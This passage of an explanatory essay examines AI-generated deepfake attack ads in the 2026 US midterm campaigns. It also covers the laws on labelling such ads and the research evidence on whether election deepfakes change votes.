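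These totals can overstate or understate AI use. They include the full cost of an ad even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. Nearly half of the ads showed AI versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, so the October count probably included a little over 100 deepfakes. The researchers surely missed some ads, because AI ads without labels are harder to recognise. The unlabelled share, about 70 percent of the ads they found, was therefore probably higher among all AI ads.

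AI ads also made up a small part of campaign ad spending. In October, AdImpact estimated total spending on political advertising at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. The AI ads known by then accounted for less than 1.4 percent of that.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributes the gap between the parties to their voters. He told Rogelberg that Republican leaders have championed AI, so their supporters are more likely to tolerate it in an ad. Democrats risk looking hypocritical if they use a tool they want to regulate. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, campaigned on not using AI and ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI".

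The labels on the attack ads varied widely. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads from the Senate Leadership Fund that showed Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, getting beauty treatments. The fund is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its ads did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia does not require them to. Ossoff called them a slippery slope "toward the destruction of truth in political debate" and said the ad should come down.

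Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, made the AI disclosure part of her attack on Governor Josh Shapiro. In her ad, a synthetic version of Shapiro said it was "created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers", then accused himself of favouring the companies that build them. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

The super PAC Front Line Action included a written and a spoken notice in its ad about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. The ad was among the most clearly labelled of the campaign and also among the harshest. It showed El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

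### The deepfakes of James Talarico

Talarico was a frequent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published a video in which he appeared to read his old social media posts to the camera. "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country," his likeness said. The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* confirms that he wrote this in 2021, and mentions a small "AI generated" watermark in a corner. But according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the committee also added commentary to the posts, having the fake Talarico say "So true. So true," as though admiring his own words.

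Citizens for Sanity, a political group, later posted six AI ads about him within several days. PolitiFact describes one in which he proclaims that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him. The group did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

The best-known of these ads came from Talarico's opponent, the state attorney general Ken Paxton, and had appeared by early September. During the primaries, Paxton had used AI against a fellow Republican, Senator John Cornyn, in a video that showed him dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat (The Texas Tribune, 2026). His ad about Talarico looks more like real footage. It opens with the candidate at a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. "In the beginning," he says, God was non-binary and not a Christian, and God said, "let there be six genders". He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face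 in crayon on an open Bible. A notice that AI generated "certain video content" then appears at the bottom of the screen, 20 seconds into the ad by Dale Leal's timing.

The ad draws on real remarks. Talarico had said in 2021 that in his faith God is non-binary, and he had made other remarks about biological sex and Christianity. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that the ad combined these remarks, changed some of the wording and removed some of the context, producing a speech he never gave. A viewer who guesses that the crayon scene is invented may still think the words are a quotation, and the notice does not correct this because it refers only to the video.

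Talarico replied that the ads "are lying about a candidate in this race" and that as a state legislator he had tried to ban such videos. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the real quotes on their own. Talarico won the seat. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms.

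### What the law requires

No US federal law specifically covers AI in political ads. Campaigns must say who paid for an ad, but not how they made it. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule for AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban is aimed mainly at people who pretend to speak for another candidate or party, so it largely doesn't cover ads that name their true sponsor.

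Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own ads, even when they consider the content false, but they may refuse ads from super PACs. A television station could therefore have refused the Senate Leadership Fund's ads about Ossoff, but not Paxton's ad about Talarico.

The states have gone further. Solender reports that four prohibit certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* says that disclosure laws typically require a clear label that people can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which software can read but viewers normally do not see.

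Texas has one of the oldest bans on election deepfakes. Its 2019 law makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election. According to KEYT, the maker must have intended both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In 2026 the 30 days began on 4 October, about a month after Paxton's ad first appeared. If his campaign kept distributing the ad after that date, a prosecutor would still have had to prove intent to deceive, and the ad's on-screen notice would have helped the defence. A bill to require disclosure at any time passed the Texas House in 2025 but never became law.

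Courts have been sceptical of the broadest laws. California passed two of these in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, published a parody of a campaign ad that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris appear to mock herself. The first law banned distributing materially deceptive election content in the months before a vote, and the second required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued, and the social network X joined the challenge to the second law.

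In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both California laws. He held that the first violated the constitutional protection of free speech because it restricted far more than the false statements that the law can already punish, such as defamation. It exempted parody only if it was labeled, and in Kohls's case the required label would have filled the screen. He rejected the second law on the narrower ground that a state cannot override Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

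Some disclosure laws could survive the rulings, because a short notice on a paid ad is a much lighter burden than a ban or a label that covers the picture. But the rulings show why it matters so much whether a campaign can pass off its deepfake as satire.

### Satire and dramatised quotes

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, relied on satire more than most. He posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October, according to Raw Story, and only a few disclosed the use of AI. In one, Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani sell a "political delusion pill". In the caption of another, the campaign says it asked AI what a truthful Hochul ad would look like, almost the same joke as the Massa campaign's caption about Milei. When the state's Democrats asked election officials to investigate one of his ads for lacking a label, Blakeman replied that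 it was satire.

The defence is strong for the pill, because nobody could think that Hochul sells one. It is weaker for the scenes in Blakeman's ads that could have happened, such as one of Hochul at an upscale dinner.

Front Line Action defended its ad about El-Sayed on different grounds, telling CNN that it was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and people associated with his campaign. The Republican committee could more fairly make that defence of its Talarico video, which used his actual posts. Campaigns have long quoted opponents selectively and had actors read out embarrassing quotes in ads. A deepfake also supplies the tone, expression and setting, which viewers treat as evidence of what the person meant. A campaign that changes the words as well, as Paxton's did, can no longer claim merely to have dramatised a quote.

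Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants argues that disclaimers can make honest ads look untrustworthy. Her group is lobbying for federal rules that would override the state laws and require a label only on "deceptive" AI content. She has a point about the synthetic handshake, which misleads nobody. But labeling would then depend on what counts as "deceptive", which Blakeman and his critics already dispute. A clearer test would be whether an ad realistically shows an identifiable person saying or doing something that did not happen. That test would cover Paxton's ad and exempt the handshake, but it would also cover realistic parodies like Kohls's.

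## What studies found about the effect on votes

Laws against election deepfakes rest partly on the belief that such fakes can change how people vote. Researchers have tested that belief in two ways. Some catalogue the fakes that circulate during a campaign and check whether the result differed from what people expected. Others run experiments, showing a fake to some volunteers but not others and comparing the two groups' opinions.

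### The CETaS reports

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published three assessments in 2024. Their numbers are hard to compare because the researchers counted something different each time.

In May, researchers listed 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024, and found AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or 17 percent, according to King's College London's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. TechInformed describes all 112 as elections since January 2023, but some had not happened yet, so the share among completed elections was probably higher. The researchers compared outcomes with expected results and found limited evidence that AI had stopped any candidate from winning.

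In September 2024, CETaS counted 16 confirmed viral fakes in the British general election that July, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It concluded that the fakes had not meaningfully changed any of the results. Most of the British fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), CETaS added that ordinary bot accounts, which flood social media with comments, had played a larger part than generative AI.

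The November report covered the American presidential election. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation there, and had analysts track three of the best-known deepfakes. One was a parody of Kamala Harris, apparently the one by Christopher Kohls. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and it peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Four of the ten accounts that spread it most belonged to news providers and a fact-checking organisation, which were reporting that it was fake. A deepfake's large audience can therefore include many people who learned of it from a debunking.

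Stockwell (2025), lead author of the November report, wrote in *Lessons Learned* that the researchers lacked evidence of any measurable impact on the American result. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, he gave a British parliamentary committee two reasons for the limited effect in 2024. First, AI fakes were few compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, the people who saw or heard them often agreed with the message already, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions rather than swaying undecided voters.

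The point about like-minded audiences is a good reason to doubt that many people switched sides. It is a weaker guide to turnout, because a fake that makes a party's supporters angrier might also make them more likely to vote, as Afifi suggested happened in Slovakia. In a survey that Gilbert + Tobin mention, 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and many were probably thinking of fakes that confirmed a decision they had already made.

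CETaS did find other harms. Some social media users could not tell whether election material was real. During the British campaign, one candidate's profile picture looked edited with AI, so a rumour spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. People also made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said the clips had distressed them. Stockwell warned that such abuse could discourage women from standing for office.

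In a 2025 update, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell reported more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk, as well as attempts to reduce turnout.

### Why the counts differ so widely

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific body, looked for any political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024 and reported incidents in 80 percent of them. By contrast, Meta reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

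Both figures can be right. The IPIE counted a country toward its 80 percent if it had a single incident, even if millions of other misleading posts circulated there. The panel's database contains 215 incidents, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, or about four per country. The IPIE also included openly artificial campaign material, which helps explain why its share is so much higher than the 17 percent in CETaS's May report.

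The IPIE classed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful and found no known source for 46 percent. But it built the database from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a malicious fake than about a candidate who used AI to translate a speech. The 69 percent therefore applies to the incidents that made the news, not to all political uses of AI.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a more reassuring conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database on the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News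 Literacy Project, an American educational group, in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes about the American election by seven to one.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, because people look for claims that fit what they already believe and will accept crude fakes if they like the message. This explains why cheapfakes do so well. But a cheapfake could change votes too, so the argument doesn't show that fakes are harmless. The cost comparison works better for a single recording, such as the New Hampshire robocall, than for personalised messages like those planned in Ajmer, because no actor could record 300,000 of them for a few hundred dollars.

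*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote people rather than attack them, because deception carries legal and reputational risks.

Evidence from private messaging is rarer. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and the political scientist Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from about 400 volunteers in three Indian villages. Among more than 2,000 items that WhatsApp marked as forwarded many times between August and October 2023, they found fewer than a dozen made with generative AI. During the election the following spring, Garimella said such items made up "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. The volunteers did not represent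 India as a whole, but a fake that spread across the country would probably have reached some of them.

Meta's figure deserves more caution because the company has an interest in a low number and its fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise.

Detection software can search far more material than fact-checkers can, but it makes mistakes. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detectors on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. The detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the texts and 6.1 percent of the images as AI-generated. These figures cover any use of AI, including routine text and illustrations, so they don't measure how common deepfakes were.

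The 6.1 percent figure for images is also unreliable. In a trial on 340 images, half of which earlier researchers had labelled as real, the detector wrongly flagged about one real image in ten, or 5.2 percent of the whole set. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1 percent of a collection that contained no AI images. It also missed about a third of the AI images in the trial. The detector evidently had a lower false-alarm rate on the campaigns' pictures, but the true share of AI images could still be well above or below 6.1 percent.

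### What experiments show about persuasion

To find out whether a fake persuades people, researchers have to choose at random who sees it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran such an experiment with a representative sample of 5,750 Americans, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Participants were given an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Up to half of them found the deepfakes credible, but the audio and text versions were about as credible. The video did not make people feel noticeably worse about Warren than the audio or text did.

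The team made its videos in 2020, and current generators produce much better ones. An experiment with genuine footage gives some idea of how much the improvement matters. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021), in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, showed 7,609 Americans videos from a set of 72 persuasive clips, transcripts of them, or nothing. People were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw the video than when they read the transcript, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more.

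No deepfake can look more real than real footage, so better generators will probably do more to make people believe fakes than to make those fakes more persuasive. But a forger can make a politician say something far more damaging than anything in genuine footage. Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, tested a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. In this experiment with 278 people, those who saw the fake thought less of the politician, though not of his party.

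People who think less of a politician may still vote for them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. A shocking deepfake might have a larger effect than an average ad, at least until the target denies it. But experiments can overstate the effect, because participants have to watch the clip and usually answer questions soon afterwards, whereas voters can scroll past it and may forget it before they vote.

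Warnings help less than lawmakers assume when they require disclosure. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the specific video they were about to watch was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The effect could be weaker in a campaign, because the videos did not show famous politicians, about whom voters already have opinions. Still, the result suggests that the small, late notice in Ken Paxton's ad about James Talarico may not have helped much, since it was much easier to miss than the warnings in the experiments.

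Voice clones are hard to recognise by ear. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and a recording of the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. Listeners identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Voters have a harder task in one respect, because nobody has told them to listen for a fake, but they also have clues that the experiment removed, such as whether a president would phone them at home on a Sunday evening.

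### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend could grow as fakes become harder to recognise. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested for this dividend in *The Liar's Dividend: Can Politicians Claim Misinformation to Evade Accountability?*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal and then read an invented response from the politician involved. In some versions the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others he accused his opponents of making the story up.

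Both responses raised support for the politician, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They succeeded when participants had read about the scandal but largely failed when participants had seen it on video. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

Denials failed against video, which is reassuring only as long as people trust video. Schiff and colleagues published their results in February 2024, before cheap tools could produce convincing scenes with matching speech, so a denial might work better today. In 2024 some Americans already claimed that President Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake, citing the colour of his skin.

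Denials can also fail in real politics, not only in surveys. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, dismissed as fabrications two audio clips in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party, the DMK, of amassing illegal wealth. Experts who examined the clips for the news site Rest of World judged the second one authentic. Thiaga Rajan lost the finance ministry in May.

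### How large an effect could go unnoticed

CETaS found no evidence that deepfakes changed an election result, but they may still have had an effect. The finding can rule out only effects large enough for the researchers to have detected.

Polls are poorly suited to measuring small effects on votes. For a party at 20 percent in a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. For the change between two such polls, it grows to about 3.5 points, so a one-point loss caused by a deepfake would be indistinguishable from chance. Pollsters would have to interview about 12,000 people for each poll to cut the margin on the change to one point. Averaging several polls reduces chance errors, but not errors that all the polls share, such as missing voters who distrust pollsters.

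A shift of less than one percentage point can still matter. In 2023, it would have mattered for the Slovak National Party, and therefore for Robert Fico's coalition.

Even a perfect poll would show only that opinion had moved, not why, because researchers have no second electorate that went through the same campaign without the deepfake. They could compare people who saw it with people who did not, but those who see a fake about a politician often dislike that politician already, so researchers would mistake an existing opinion for an effect of the fake.

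Researchers often cannot find out who saw a fake. They can see private messages only if users share them, and platforms have closed or restricted many of the tools that once gave access to public posts. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, describe months of work on an archive of political AI content that ended with 71 examples. Political consultants sent them very little. Meta and Google labelled some ads as digitally created but left the label out of the data researchers can download, so the team had to look through the ads one at a time.

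Brennen and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether AI is undermining elections or the fears were overblown, and they quote the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay as an example of overconfidence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their database may be missing many entries, but their claim that cheapfakes were much more common than deepfakes is still fairly safe because several separate counts support it. Their claim that AI misinformation had much less impact than people feared is weaker because none of those counts measured votes.

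Although data is missing, large effects are less plausible than small ones. A deepfake that moved a national result by five points would have had to reach a large part of the electorate and persuade many viewers. Some of them would have sent it to journalists or fact-checkers, and a sudden shift that large would probably have shown up in the polls. CETaS looked for such cases in 2024 and found none. Small effects remain possible, especially in local elections, where Stockwell notes that voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed his defeat on a deepfake ad, but losing candidates are not neutral judges of why they lost.

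Much of the evidence is also ageing. The 2024 reports from CETaS and the counts by the IPIE, Meta, Garimella, and Kapoor and Narayanan all describe fakes made with 2023 and 2024 generators. The deepfakes of Warren and the Dutch politician are older still. Wittenberg's experiment is less likely to become outdated because it used genuine footage.

Both of CETaS's reasons for the limited effect in 2024 are weaker for the 2026 American midterms. The growth in AI-made ads shows that there were no longer only a few AI fakes. Television ads also reach people who did not choose to see them, so their viewers are less likely than a partisan account's followers to agree with the message already.

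Javaid's article about the midterms appeared under a headline stating that AI-generated ads "didn't sway voters". Talarico won his seat despite the deepfakes of him, but he could still have lost votes because of them.
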